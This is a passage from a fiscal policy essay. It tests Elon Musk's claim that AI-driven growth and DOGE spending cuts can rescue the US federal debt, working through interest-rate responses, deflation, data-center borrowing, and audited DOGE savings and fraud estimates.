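Real growth of 10 percent a year would halve the debt ratio in about 17 years, but only if the average interest rate stays at 3.4 percent and prices rise by 2 percent a year. Faster growth would probably push interest rates up, and Musk expects AI to push prices down, either of which would make the debt harder to outgrow.

### Why faster growth raises interest rates

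Interest rates depend on how much people want to save and how much companies want to borrow. Someone who expects to earn twice as much in ten years has little reason to save today, while companies want to borrow more to invest. If a $25,000 robot did $100,000 worth of work a year, as in the base case for robots, a company could borrow at 50 percent interest to buy one and still make money. With less saving and more borrowing, lenders can charge more, and the Treasury has to match what they could earn elsewhere.

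The Ramsey rule, which takes its name from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey on how much a nation should save, describes the saving side:

real interest rate = *ρ* + *θ* × growth in consumption per person.

Here *ρ* is the extra return people want simply for waiting, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1 percent, *θ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Someone who saves $100 will be 2 percent richer next year, so each dollar will matter about 2 percent less to them, and they want another 1 percent for the wait. They therefore need about $103 back, a real interest rate of 3 percent. If they expected 10 percent growth, they would need about $111. With a *θ* of 2, the interest rate would be 5 percent at 2 percent growth and 21 percent at 10 percent growth.

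CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, according to Dynan and colleagues. In its projections, an extra half point of TFP growth adds about half a point to GDP growth, so CBO's rule is close to the Ramsey rule with a *θ* of 1. In a CBO scenario that American Action Forum summarizes, TFP growth and interest rates are both half a point lower. Debt still reaches 211 percent of GDP in 2054, because the lower rates offset only part of the effect of slower growth.

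In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, debt after 30 years would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP if interest rates did not rise, so higher rates cancel nearly a quarter of the possible reduction in debt.

The actual response could be larger or smaller. Dynan and colleagues note that an AI boom might attract foreign capital, which would hold rates down, or require continuing investment in computers and power plants, which would push them up. Rates could also rise if people who own shares start spending more as soon as share prices rise, before the growth arrives. But if most of the new income went to rich households, which save more of what they earn, there would be more money to lend, and the Treasury would pay less interest.

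The Ramsey rule also gives a rough estimate of the growth that bond investors expect. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.01 percent on 4 December 2026. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) divides this into 2.11 percent for expected inflation and a real yield of 2.90 percent. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *θ* at 1, that real yield implies consumption growth of 1.9 percent a year. If investors expected ordinary growth for two years and 10 percent a year after that, the real yield would be above 9 percent. The rule is too imprecise to distinguish 2 percent growth from 3, and investors may be wrong, but they clearly don't expect growth to accelerate on Musk's timetable.

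### If rates rose as much as growth

Nobody knows whether CBO's rule would hold for the eight extra percentage points of growth that Musk predicts. If it did, the interest rate would rise from 3.4 to 11.6 percent, though the average rate on the debt would take some years to reach that level.

The table shows the debt ratio with 10 percent real growth and different interest rate responses. It assumes the average rate stays at 3.4 percent in the first year and then closes a third of the remaining gap each year. The other inputs are the same as in the break-even example.

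| Rise in interest rates for each extra point of growth | Eventual interest rate (%) | Debt ratio after 3 years (%) | Debt ratio after 10 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 86 | 63 |
| 0.5 points | 7.5 | 89 | 80 |
| 1 point (CBO's rule) | 11.6 | 92 | 101 |
| 2 points | 19.8 | 98 | 160 |

Under CBO's rule, the debt ratio falls to 92 percent while most of the debt still carries its old rate. The ratio then climbs back to where it began, because interest adds to the debt almost as fast as nominal GDP grows. If rates rose by two points for each point of growth, the debt ratio after ten years would be well above the 122 percent that the same equation gives for growth of 1.8 percent. Economists commonly use values of *θ* between 1 and 2, so the last row is pessimistic but not absurd.

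Interest rates that rise with growth would be a more serious problem for Musk's argument than the modest interest costs in most forecasts suggest. If rates keep up with growth, growth can't shrink the existing debt relative to GDP for long, and the outcome depends on the primary deficit. Double-digit growth could still close that deficit, but only if Congress let spending grow much more slowly than GDP.

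According to AEI, CBO estimates that the 2025 tax law's effect on growth will reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years, while higher interest rates will add $405 billion. Only part of the $405 billion comes from growth, because the law also increased government borrowing, which itself raises rates.

### How soon higher rates reach the budget

Interest rates can rise as soon as investors expect growth, but tax revenue rises only once the growth arrives. If investors became convinced in 2027 that a boom would start in 2029, the government would pay higher interest for two years before it collected any extra tax.

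Treasury securities have an average of about six years left until they mature, but they range from bills that mature within weeks to bonds that last 30 years. More than $10 trillion of the debt matures within a year. Besides refinancing that debt, the Treasury has to borrow to cover new deficits. It borrowed $742 billion from private investors between July and September 2026 and expects to borrow $618 billion in the next quarter and $800 billion in the quarter after that, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026).

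Current rates apply to around $12 trillion of borrowing each year, so one extra percentage point would cost $120 billion a year. Once it applied to all $33 trillion of debt, it would cost $330 billion a year, or nearly a third of what the government now pays in net interest.

The increase happens as the Treasury replaces maturing debt with new debt at higher interest rates. On 15 November 2026, for example, about $97 billion of privately held notes and bonds matured, and the Treasury offered $125 billion of new securities to replace them and raise extra cash (McMaster, 2026, *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster*). The ten-year notes that matured that day had paid 2 percent since 2016, while new ones pay about 5 percent.

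Small increases in interest rates matter if they last. In one scenario in CBO's 2023 report *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, the average interest rate rises above the baseline by an additional 0.05 percentage points each year. Debt in 2053 reaches 231 percent of GDP, compared with 181 percent in the baseline. That 50-point increase is larger than the 44-point reduction CBO calculated for an extra half point of TFP growth.

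### What data center borrowing has done to yields

The 10-year Treasury yield rose from a little over 4 percent early in 2026 to 5.29 percent in the autumn, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). It later dipped below 5 percent but had returned to 5.06 percent by the start of December. The Federal Reserve also raised its short-term benchmark rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent in September, although CBO (2026) had assumed that it would cut the rate to 3.4 percent by the end of the year. At the end of November, Tiarsmith (2026), in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, expected the Fed to raise rates again.

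Fed chair Kevin Warsh attributes part of the rise in long-term yields to the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers. "The competition for capital is real," he said in September (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). He also named stronger economic growth and the war with Iran as causes. He did not mention the federal deficit, the reason most bond investors give, according to Roytburg.

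The borrowing is large. The five biggest hyperscalers issued $121 billion of bonds in the United States in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Srini Ramaswamy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put AI-related bonds at roughly 15 percent of the Treasury's total when measured by duration, which reflects how much interest-rate risk investors take on. He called that "a huge number". Musk's SpaceX has raised $25 billion in the same market, according to Aviva Investors (2026).

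The most direct test comes from AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. Its economists looked at 14 bond sales by five hyperscalers between January 2023 and October 2026. On the days the companies announced them, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). Most of the increase was in real yields, and expected inflation did not change significantly. If all 14 effects had been permanent, they would add up to about half a percentage point over nearly four years. AMRO cites other research suggesting that such effects fade quickly, but also notes that investors often anticipate large sales, so the rise on announcement days may be only part of the effect.

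Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, instead blames the deficit for higher yields. During the technology boom around 2000, American companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers as a group, so Brooks concludes that the government is using up the savings. This is good evidence that the deficit matters more, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Companies that save less leave less for the Treasury to borrow, even if they remain net savers. The data also end before much of this year's borrowing.

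PIMCO, a large bond investor, also thinks the effect of AI debt on yields is overstated. It calculated that yields had risen by about 0.51 percentage points since the war began, and that changed expectations about the Fed accounted for 0.38 points of the rise. But investors may expect higher rates from the Fed partly because the AI boom has strengthened the economy, so PIMCO's figures are better evidence against an effect from AI debt than against an effect from growth.

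AI borrowing has probably raised Treasury yields a little, though less than the deficit, the war and the Fed have together. Even a small increase would matter, because some models show only modest savings from AI. CBO estimates that rates 0.1 percentage points higher through 2036 would add nearly $400 billion to deficits, about as much as the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects AI will save over a decade.

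### "Significant deflation"

Musk told Kamath that AI and robots would probably cause "significant deflation". Kamath suggested that interest rates would then fall to zero and the debt would become a smaller problem, and Musk agreed that this was most likely, according to The Singju Post. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would make deflation, not inflation, the main economic challenge (Fortune, 2026).

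Deflation is bad for anyone who owes a fixed number of dollars. If prices fell by 3 percent a year for ten years, a dollar would buy 36 percent more than it does now. The $33 trillion the government owes today would then have the buying power of $45 trillion at current prices.

Falling prices also slow nominal growth. If output grows by 10 percent and prices fall by 3 percent, nominal GDP grows by 1.10 × 0.97 − 1, or 6.7 percent. With the inputs of the break-even example, the debt ratio after one year is

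1.01 × 1.034 / 1.067 + 0.026 = 1.005,

or 100.5 percent. Real growth is more than five times what CBO projects, and the ratio has fallen by half a point.

The table extends the calculation to ten years and adds other interest rates, which apply to all the debt from the start.

| Change in prices (% a year) | Average interest rate (%) | Debt ratio after 1 year (%) | Debt ratio after 10 years (%) |
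|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3.4 | 95.7 | 63 |
| 0 | 3.4 | 97.5 | 74 |
| −3 | 3.4 | 100.5 | 96 |
| −3 | 0 | 97.3 | 73 |
| −3 | 6.1 | 103.1 | 121 |

Deflation would also reduce the savings on retirement benefits. Social Security payments rise with prices, but the law does not cut them when prices fall. Retirees simply get no annual increase, as happened in 2010, 2011 and 2016. With 10 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation, an existing retiree's benefit would shrink by about 9 percent a year relative to nominal GDP. If prices instead fell by 3 percent a year, with the same real growth, it would shrink by only about 6 percent.

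Rapid growth and falling prices have occurred together before. Between 1875 and 1896, American output grew by about 4 percent a year while prices fell by nearly 2 percent a year. The federal debt still shrank, because the government ran a surplus every year until 1894. But falling prices made fixed mortgages harder for farmers to repay, and their anger about this dominated the election of 1896.

That deflation happened under a gold standard, which limited how much money the country could create. Musk's argument depends on a similar limit, and he told Kamath that it would be impossible to increase the money supply as fast as output. But no physical limit stops a modern central bank from creating more money. Prices also depend on how often people spend each dollar. In 2020 the money supply grew by about 25 percent and output fell, yet consumer prices rose by little more than 1 percent because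 people held on to much of the money.

### Whether deflation is avoidable or harmless

The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation and could try to prevent deflation by cutting interest rates and buying bonds. Central banks struggle with deflation mainly when rates are already near zero, but growth of 10 percent would probably come with high rates that the Fed could cut. Keeping inflation at 2 percent would then require total dollar spending to grow by about 12 percent a year. If people spent money as readily as they do now, the money supply would have to grow just as fast.

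This requires the Fed to be willing to create that much money and investors to trust its reasons. Roytburg reports that Warsh expects AI to hold inflation down eventually. According to Lawder and Cowan, before he took office Warsh cited AI's productivity gains to argue for lower interest rates, as did the Trump administration. If investors came to think the Fed was keeping rates low to help the government, long-term rates could rise. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that CBO's director acknowledged that risk in February.

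Few forecasters or investors currently expect deflation. CBO expects inflation to return to about 2 percent in 2030 and stay there, and bond prices imply an average of 2.11 percent over the next ten years. If prices began falling by 3 percent a year in 2029, the ten-year average would be about −2 percent. Deflation is therefore one of the least likely parts of Musk's forecast, and his argument about the debt is stronger without it.

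If interest rates went to zero, as Kamath suggested, that would solve much of the problem. With prices falling by 3 percent and no interest on the debt, the ratio would drop to 73 percent in ten years. But the average rate could not reach zero until the Treasury had refinanced its older bonds. To fully match the effect of 2 percent inflation, the average rate would have to fall to −1.7 percent, which few investors would accept when they could hold cash instead.

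Interest rates would also have to stay at zero during a boom. If prices fall by 3 percent a year, a bond that pays no interest gives a real return of about 3 percent, close to what investors get today with ordinary growth. Kamath's scenario therefore works only if double-digit growth has almost no effect on real interest rates. Under CBO's rule, the interest rate would be about 6 percent even with falling prices, and the debt ratio would rise to 121 percent, as the last row of the table shows. Japan had near-zero rates and falling prices for much of the 2000s, but its economy was weak and few companies wanted to borrow. If American companies could borrow at zero interest during a robot boom, they would borrow and spend so much that prices would probably stop falling.

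A better defense of Musk is that AI could make many things cheap without lowering prices overall. Televisions have become more than 90 percent cheaper since the late 1990s, after adjusting for quality, while the general price level has roughly doubled. Suppose goods and services that robots and AI can produce make up half of all spending, and their prices fall by 8 percent a year. Average inflation would still be 2 percent if all other prices rose by 12 percent a year.

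Those other prices can rise that fast only if people's incomes do too, so the new wealth would have to reach enough people to bid up rents, land and personal services. The debt ratio would then fall as it does with ordinary inflation. But these averages would overstate the government's gain if health care and the other services the government pays for were in the half that kept getting more expensive.

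## How much time the DOGE cuts bought

Each year, the DOGE cuts probably save the government no more than it borrows in one or two weeks. Auditors and journalists have compared DOGE's claims with contract records, and the Treasury publishes what the government spends, so this can be checked without a forecast about AI.

### From $2 trillion to $215 billion

According to Rogelberg's *‘No, we didn’t’* (2026), DOGE initially said it could cut up to $2 trillion from the federal budget. That would have eliminated the whole deficit. By February 2025 Musk was talking about halving the deficit through "competence and caring", a claim that Reason's *Elon Musk Implausibly Claims 'Competence and Caring' Can Cut the Federal Budget* (2025) disputes. In March he told the Fox News host Bret Baier that the goal was to reduce spending from $7 trillion to $6 trillion, and he called a 15 percent cut "really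 quite achievable" (Rev's transcript, *Musk and DOGE on Bret Baier*).

Later that spring, Musk said DOGE had saved $160 billion so far and conceded that it would be hard to get close to $1 trillion, Fortune reported. He said it depended on "how much pain is the Cabinet and the Congress willing to take".

DOGE last updated its public list of savings, the "Wall of Receipts", on 1 January 2026. The list shows $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases, and another $105 billion from staff cuts, regulatory changes and other categories, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The total of $215 billion is about a tenth of the original target. It will probably remain DOGE's final figure, because the organization formally ended on 4 July 2026 and the White House plans no final report on its performance, according to MeriTalk.

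The real shortfall is larger than the difference between these numbers. Musk's $1 trillion was a target for cutting yearly spending, whereas the $215 billion is a running total that includes contracts lasting several years. Some of the $215 billion may not save the government money at all, since looser regulation mostly saves money for companies.

### What auditors could confirm

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the $110 billion and could not confirm much of it. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that DOGE had not used its stated method for most of the contract savings. DOGE also gave too little information for anyone to verify the method for 96 percent of the grant savings.

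The list includes $1.7 billion in claimed savings from a Defense Department contract for IT services at more than 700 military medical facilities. Columbia Gorge News reports that DOGE marked the contract for termination, then met Pentagon officials and agreed to leave it alone, so the government saved nothing. Agencies were already ending 108 of the 264 leases on the list before DOGE existed. The 264 leases come to $53.5 million, which the government borrows in about 15 minutes.

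Politico calculated a total for contracts in 2025, which GAO did not do. According to Gizmodo, Politico's reporters could trace $32.7 billion of the $52.8 billion in claimed savings to particular contracts, and they put the actual savings at about $1.4 billion. CBS News checked three of the largest entries, all for COVID-19 testing and treatment. DOGE claimed $6.4 billion in savings for them, but the actual savings were under $200 million, less than 3 percent of the claim. GovSpend, a company that sells data on government contracts, found that DOGE had tracked contracts worth about $329 billion but that agencies had formally released only $2.51 billion of committed money.

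Much of the gap comes from the difference between a contract's ceiling and what the agency spends. Suppose an agency signs a contract with a ceiling of $100 million, expects to use $40 million and has already spent $35 million. Canceling it saves $5 million, but subtracting past spending from the ceiling gives $65 million.

The lowest estimates are probably too low. They count only money that agencies have formally released, which leaves out orders the agencies would have placed later, and some of those savings are real. But when an agency cancels a contract, it can often spend the money Congress provided on something else, and the law may require it to. Borrowing is certain to fall only if Congress withdraws the money. In July 2025 it withdrew about $9 billion, mostly from foreign aid.

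The largest lasting saving is probably in pay. Federal civilian employment fell by about a tenth in 2025, and Riedl estimates that a cut of that size saves $30 billion a year. DOGE was not responsible for every departure, and agencies may replace some employees with contractors. But the estimate leaves out grants, contracts and foreign aid that the government has stopped funding. Doubling it to $60 billion a year generously allows for those savings.

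### Spending kept rising

Federal spending rose from about $6.8 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $7.0 trillion in 2025 and $7.4 trillion in 2026. The deficit shrank slightly in 2025, but only because revenue grew by $317 billion, as CBO reported. Rogelberg reports that a DOGE staffer, asked in a deposition whether the effort had reduced the deficit, answered, "No, we didn't."

Spending rose, but it could have risen even faster without the DOGE cuts, because interest and benefits for retired people grow every year without any new decision by Congress. CBO's projection from January 2025, when DOGE was just starting, gives a fairer comparison. CBO expected the government to spend $7.0 trillion that fiscal year, and the government spent that amount.

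A saving of $20 billion or $30 billion could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison, but one of $200 billion could do so only if other spending had unexpectedly risen by about as much. The test is weaker for staff cuts, because many of the people who agreed to resign stayed on the payroll until the end of the fiscal year.

### What the cuts cost

The government paid those people for months while most of them did no work. It also had to rehire some critical staff it had cut, as Ma notes in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (2026).

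Estimates of the total cost are much less reliable. Bastion Daily, an unsigned news site, weighs at least $135 billion in costs against DOGE's savings, a figure it credits to CBS News. The figure appears to come from an April 2025 estimate by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that supports the federal workforce, which counted paid leave, rehiring and lost productivity. Much of this is a loss to the public but not an extra cost to the Treasury, which would have paid the same salaries if everyone had stayed at work. Subtracting the whole $135 billion from DOGE's savings would therefore exaggerate how much these costs added to the deficit.

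Lost tax revenue does increase the deficit. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. Bastion Daily reports that this could reduce revenue by $198 billion. It doesn't give a period, but the figure matches a ten-year estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale. A loss of around $20 billion a year would cancel two-thirds of the $30 billion saved on pay across the whole government. The loss would build up slowly, because audits take years and people need time to notice that the agency is checking less.

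DOGE also made cuts at the Treasury bureau that sends out most federal payments. A union representative estimated that layoffs would remove up to a quarter of its 3,300 employees, according to *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026), a critical account by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project. The affected work includes collecting overdue debts for other agencies.

### Converting savings into time

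The government's deficits in fiscal 2025 and 2026 averaged about $1.9 trillion, or $5.2 billion a day. At that rate, a saving of $200 billion replaces about 38 days of borrowing.

This conversion is slightly unfair to Musk. If bankruptcy depends on the debt ratio, each dollar saved buys more time, because the ratio rises more slowly than the debt itself. In the debt equation, with real growth of 1.8 percent and the other inputs of the break-even example, the ratio rises from 101 to 122 percent in ten years. The last two columns below show how much later it would reach 122 percent with each saving. Yearly savings grow in line with GDP.

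| Saving | Borrowing it replaces | Delay if made once | Delay if made every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (target in March 2025) | 27 weeks | 17 months | Ratio falls instead |
| $215 billion (DOGE's final claim) | 41 days | 16 weeks | 4 years 7 months |
| $200 billion (Musk's upper figure for payment codes) | 38 days | 15 weeks | 4 years 2 months |
| $110 billion (contracts, grants and leases) | 21 days | 8 weeks | 1 year 11 months |
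| $60 billion (generous estimate) | 12 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| $30 billion (pay only) | 6 days | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| $1.4 billion (Politico's figure for contracts) | 6 hours | 18 hours | 1 week |

Saving $30 billion every year delays the debt for longer than saving $215 billion once, so DOGE's staff cuts are probably worth more than all its canceled contracts, provided that future governments don't rehire. If lost tax revenue reaches $20 billion a year, the annual saving on pay shrinks to $10 billion and the delay to about two months.

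The original plan, in the first row, was ambitious. A permanent cut of $1 trillion a year would have slightly exceeded the primary deficit, and the debt ratio would have started to fall without AI. Musk's later claim that only AI and robots can solve the debt partly reflects his failure to make that cut.

The July 2025 tax law also took away far more time than the DOGE cuts gained. CBO estimates that the law adds $4.7 trillion to deficits through 2035, while even $60 billion a year in savings would total only about $0.6 trillion over a decade.

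### Half a trillion dollars of fraud

Musk told Patel there was much more to save. When Patel asked how much fraud came from dead people whom Social Security still lists as alive, Musk replied that GAO had put fraud at roughly half a trillion dollars during the Biden administration. He acknowledged that the figure covered more than Social Security.

Musk quoted the top of a wide range from a real estimate. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) put the government's direct losses from fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, or 3 to 7 percent of average federal commitments. GAO published it under Biden, but the data cover fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and three of those five years fell mostly under Trump, as the Independent Center's *Musk Gets It Right and Wrong on Social Security and Medicare* points out.

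GAO collected records from 12 agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal commitments. It divided fraud into cases confirmed by a court or similar body, suspected cases, and undetected fraud. No data exist on undetected fraud, so GAO tried several assumptions about how it relates to detected fraud. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Ninety percent of the results fell between $233 billion and $521 billion.

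GAO's method is a reasonable way to estimate hidden fraud, but it can't be used to identify which payments to stop. GAO warned against applying its percentages to single programs or using them to predict future losses. It also linked the upper part of its range to higher-risk periods, including the pandemic. GAO separately estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits between April 2020 and May 2023. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found about $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic loans, although the agency estimated $36 billion. Those emergency programs have ended, so fraud today is probably closer to the bottom of GAO's range, unless new schemes have replaced the old ones.

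The White House budget office under Biden called the estimate "not plausible", according to The Center Square. The office assumed that interest payments and some other large parts of the budget involve little or no fraud, and calculated that the remaining programs would need an implausibly high fraud rate for the estimate to be right. GAO objected that the office had no data to support its assumptions and had misused the percentages. But if some programs have almost no fraud, the rest must have a higher rate than the average, so the office's calculation gives fair reason to doubt the top of the range. The Trump administration now says that fraud costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is consistent with any figure in the range.

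Eliminating fraud, even at the low estimate of $233 billion a year, would cut the deficit by about an eighth. But no organization eliminates all fraud, and the government can't stop it by canceling contracts when it doesn't know where most of the fraud is.

### Dead people in the Social Security records

Musk said Social Security's records listed 20 million people over 115 as alive. The actual number was lower. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death. About 13.3 million of them were born before 1907 and another 2.4 million between 1907 and 1913, so between 13 million and 16 million would have been over 115 when Musk spoke.

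Social Security was paying only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million, or one in 430. The Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the United States, so most of the 44,000 could have been alive. Social Security has also stopped payments automatically at age 115 since 2015. Most of the deaths missing from its records occurred decades ago, before electronic reporting.

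Musk's main argument was about fraud against agencies other than Social Security. He told Patel that criminals use a dead person's identity to claim money from another agency, which checks Social Security's records and finds the person listed as alive, a scheme he called a "bank shot". The inspector general supports part of this argument. Other agencies do use Social Security's list of deaths to prevent improper payments, and the list omits more than one in ten of the deaths it should include.

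Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. This is evidence that people use false numbers to work, not that they use them to collect benefits. The inspector general doesn't estimate how much other agencies lose in payments obtained with these numbers, and Musk gave no estimate when Patel asked for one.

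Musk was right that the government should fix the records. Social Security estimated in 2015 that marking these people as presumed dead would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million, and decided that the benefit was too small. Preventing even $10 million of fraud would have covered the cost. But nothing in the audit suggests that the fix would noticeably reduce a $2 trillion deficit.

### Patel's $70 billion

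Patel responded to Musk's half-trillion-dollar figure by citing a report from the inspector general. He said the report had found about $70 billion of Social Security fraud over seven years, or $10 billion a year, and asked where the other $490 billion was.

The source is evidently SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Preventing, Detecting, and Recovering Improper Payments* (2024). It gives $71.8 billion for the eight fiscal years from 2015 to 2022, or about $9 billion a year. More importantly, the figure measures improper payments, not fraud. Most were overpayments, but some were underpayments. Social Security attributes them to people failing to report changes in their circumstances and to its own delays in updating records.

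So Patel overstated the fraud that the inspector general had found and used the wrong figure to test Musk's claim. Reviewers of improper payments check whether the documents are there, and they can miss a convincing forgery. Actual fraud could therefore be higher or lower than $9 billion a year. Patel also compared one program with the whole government. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) gives a government-wide figure of $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, across 64 programs. That figure omits some risky programs, so it can't disprove an estimate of $500 billion. But it shows that agencies can currently identify much less than Musk's figure, and that much of what they identify is error.

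### Mandatory payment codes

Musk's most specific claim about savings was about changing the Treasury's payment systems. He told Patel that requiring a code and some explanation with each payment would probably save $100 billion to $200 billion a year. He had given the lower figure in an early 2025 interview with Rogan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk claims DOGE changes to Treasury could save $100 billion per year*. By December he was crediting DOGE with avoiding as much as $200 billion a year in "zombie payments", meaning payments that continue automatically after the reason for them has gone.

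The code is the Treasury Account Symbol, which identifies the account that Congress funded. In February 2025, DOGE announced that the field had been optional for about $4.7 trillion of payments and would now be required (Schenk, 2025, *Term 'Treasury Access Symbol' Did NOT Exist Before DOGE X Post*). DOGE's post mistakenly called it the "Treasury Access Symbol".

Tankus (2025), in *I asked Former Bureau of the Fiscal Service Employees*, argues that Musk misunderstood the system. Tankus is a strong critic of DOGE, and the former employees spoke anonymously. They said the agency requesting a payment must decide whether it is proper, because the Treasury lacks the necessary information. One said the bureau "is never gonna know whether someone needs a wheelchair or not". Tankus says it is false that payments lacked a code, and describes the narrower problem that auditors can't easily trace one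 transaction through every account it affects. The government was already working to fix this by fiscal 2028.

Tankus and DOGE may both be partly right, since an agency can know which account a payment comes from and still leave the field blank when it sends the request to the Treasury. Filling in the field makes spending easier to audit, but it would stop few false claims. If a clinic bills Medicare for a wheelchair that nobody received, the payment still carries a valid Medicare code. A code could catch a payment with no funding behind it, and an honest explanation might expose a subscription that an agency had forgotten to cancel.

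Checking who receives the money is more promising. Senator Ernst's office supports letting the Treasury check whether a bank account or Social Security number is valid and belongs to the person being paid. Its summary of a related bill includes a DOGE estimate that better controls could nearly end improper direct payments. Such checks could well save billions of dollars because they would catch stolen identities that an account code can't, though they would not catch a real doctor billing for treatment that never took place.

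Agencies reported $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, so even eliminating all of them would not save $200 billion a year. The total was up from $162 billion the year before, but that increase is weak evidence against the codes because agencies often base their estimates on payments made earlier. The spending totals are stronger evidence, because they show no sign of a $200 billion annual saving.

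### From 90 percent to $750 billion

When Patel pressed him, Musk tried to estimate waste and fraud from a general principle. He said that a government with no fraud is impossible, and that calling the government 90 percent efficient would be generous. Ten percent of $7.5 trillion is $750 billion, so he reasoned that the true figure must be higher.

The multiplication is correct, but the 90 percent is a guess. The government's imperfection doesn't show that it loses 10 percent, since it would also be imperfect if it lost 1, 3 or 7 percent. Musk's only evidence came from PayPal, the payments company he once ran, where keeping fraud to about 1 percent of payments took great skill and effort. He argued that the government tries less hard and must therefore lose much more. At PayPal's rate, the government would lose $75 billion, a tenth of Musk's figure.

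The government spends about $1 trillion on net interest, which offers little opportunity for fraud, and around $1.6 trillion on Social Security, where the inspector general found that 0.84 percent of payments were improper. If these figures are right, waste and fraud would have to make up about 15 percent of the remaining $4.9 trillion or so for the total to reach $750 billion. That is about twice the top of GAO's range for fraud.

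Waste could make up the difference, because it has no fixed definition. PolitiFact explains that fraud involves wrongdoing, while waste means careless use of money. Someone who thinks a whole program is pointless can count all of it as waste, and many economists would add subsidies and weapons that the military doesn't want. But Congress approved that spending, and careful bookkeeping won't remove it. Musk combined fraud and waste, which made a political disagreement about what the government should pay for look like a failure to catch criminals.

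### When buying time helps

The cuts can save the country only if growth arrives during the extra time they provided. If it arrives sooner, that time hardly matters. Real growth of 10 percent would lower the debt ratio by about 5 points in its first year. DOGE's entire claimed saving of $215 billion would lower it by 0.7 points, which such growth would do in under seven weeks. On Musk's timetable, growth would arrive decades before it was needed.

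If growth from AI and robots is far away, cuts of this size are too small to stabilize the debt-to-GDP ratio. CBO projects that the ratio will rise by 19 percentage points by 2036. Saving $60 billion every year would prevent about 2 points of that increase.

The cuts would be decisive only if growth arrived in the narrow range of dates between these cases. Suppose growth is equally likely to arrive at any time from ten years before bankruptcy to ten years after it. Saving $60 billion a year, which would delay bankruptcy by one year, would then have a 1 in 20 chance of rescuing the country. A two-week delay would have a chance of about 1 in 500. If DOGE had saved $215 billion every year, the chance would be almost 1 in 4.

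Treating the DOGE cuts as a 5 percent chance of preventing national bankruptcy, which would be well worth four months of Musk's time, overstates their value. A debt crisis has no fixed date at which the country fails. Congress would probably respond to rising interest rates by raising taxes or cutting benefits, and a slightly smaller debt would make that response slightly less painful.

### Interest rates and hindsight

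DOGE could also have bought time by convincing investors that Washington would control its budget, since they might then have accepted lower interest on Treasury bonds. CBO estimates that rates 0.1 percentage points lower through 2036 would save nearly $400 billion. That is more than the government would save on pay over the same period by cutting a tenth of the federal workforce, and it would not depend on the accuracy of DOGE's own figures.

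There is little sign that DOGE lowered Treasury yields. The 10-year yield fell from about 4.8 percent in mid-January 2025 to about 4.2 percent in early March, but investors were also worried that tariffs would slow the economy, and such worries tend to lower yields. Yields rose again in April, and Moody's downgraded the government's credit rating in May, while Musk was still in Washington. Two months later Congress passed the tax law, which gave investors much better evidence of its intentions than any canceled contract. At most, yields might have been slightly higher without DOGE.

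Judging DOGE only by its result is also unfair, because it was a gamble. In January 2025 nobody had tried to cut spending in quite this way, with a powerful outsider, the president's support and access to agencies' computer systems. Even a one-in-ten chance of saving $1 trillion a year would have been worth $100 billion a year on average. If DOGE had stopped after a few months without doing much damage, the attempt would have been easy to defend.

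But some of the obstacles were foreseeable from the start. Agencies committed a little over $2 trillion through contracts, grants and leases in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, so saving $1 trillion there would have meant canceling nearly half of that amount. Most other spending goes to benefits and interest, which an adviser to the president has no legal power to cut. The harm from losing tax collectors was also foreseeable. A smaller effort focused on payment checks and death records would have risked less and kept most of what was useful.

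### Musk's later verdicts

In December 2025 Musk told the podcaster Katie Miller, a former DOGE spokeswoman, that DOGE had been "somewhat successful". Asked whether he would do it again, he replied, "I don't think so," and said he would have worked on his companies instead, as Barrow reports in *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’* (2025). He mentioned the protesters who had burned Tesla cars.

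By the time Musk told Patel in February 2026 that DOGE was meant to give AI and robots enough time, he had already said he would not repeat it. The explanation may still have been sincere, since he had described the cuts to Rogan as a longer runway the previous October. But his unwillingness to repeat DOGE suggests he did not think the extra time had been worth what he lost by it.

Musk admitted to Isaacson in October 2026 that he had got carried away, and said he should have stayed in the background for a month or two instead of spending four months in the White House, Stan reports. He suggested that Trump was unlikely to make cuts his main goal because stopping waste makes enemies and "President Trump likes to be liked".

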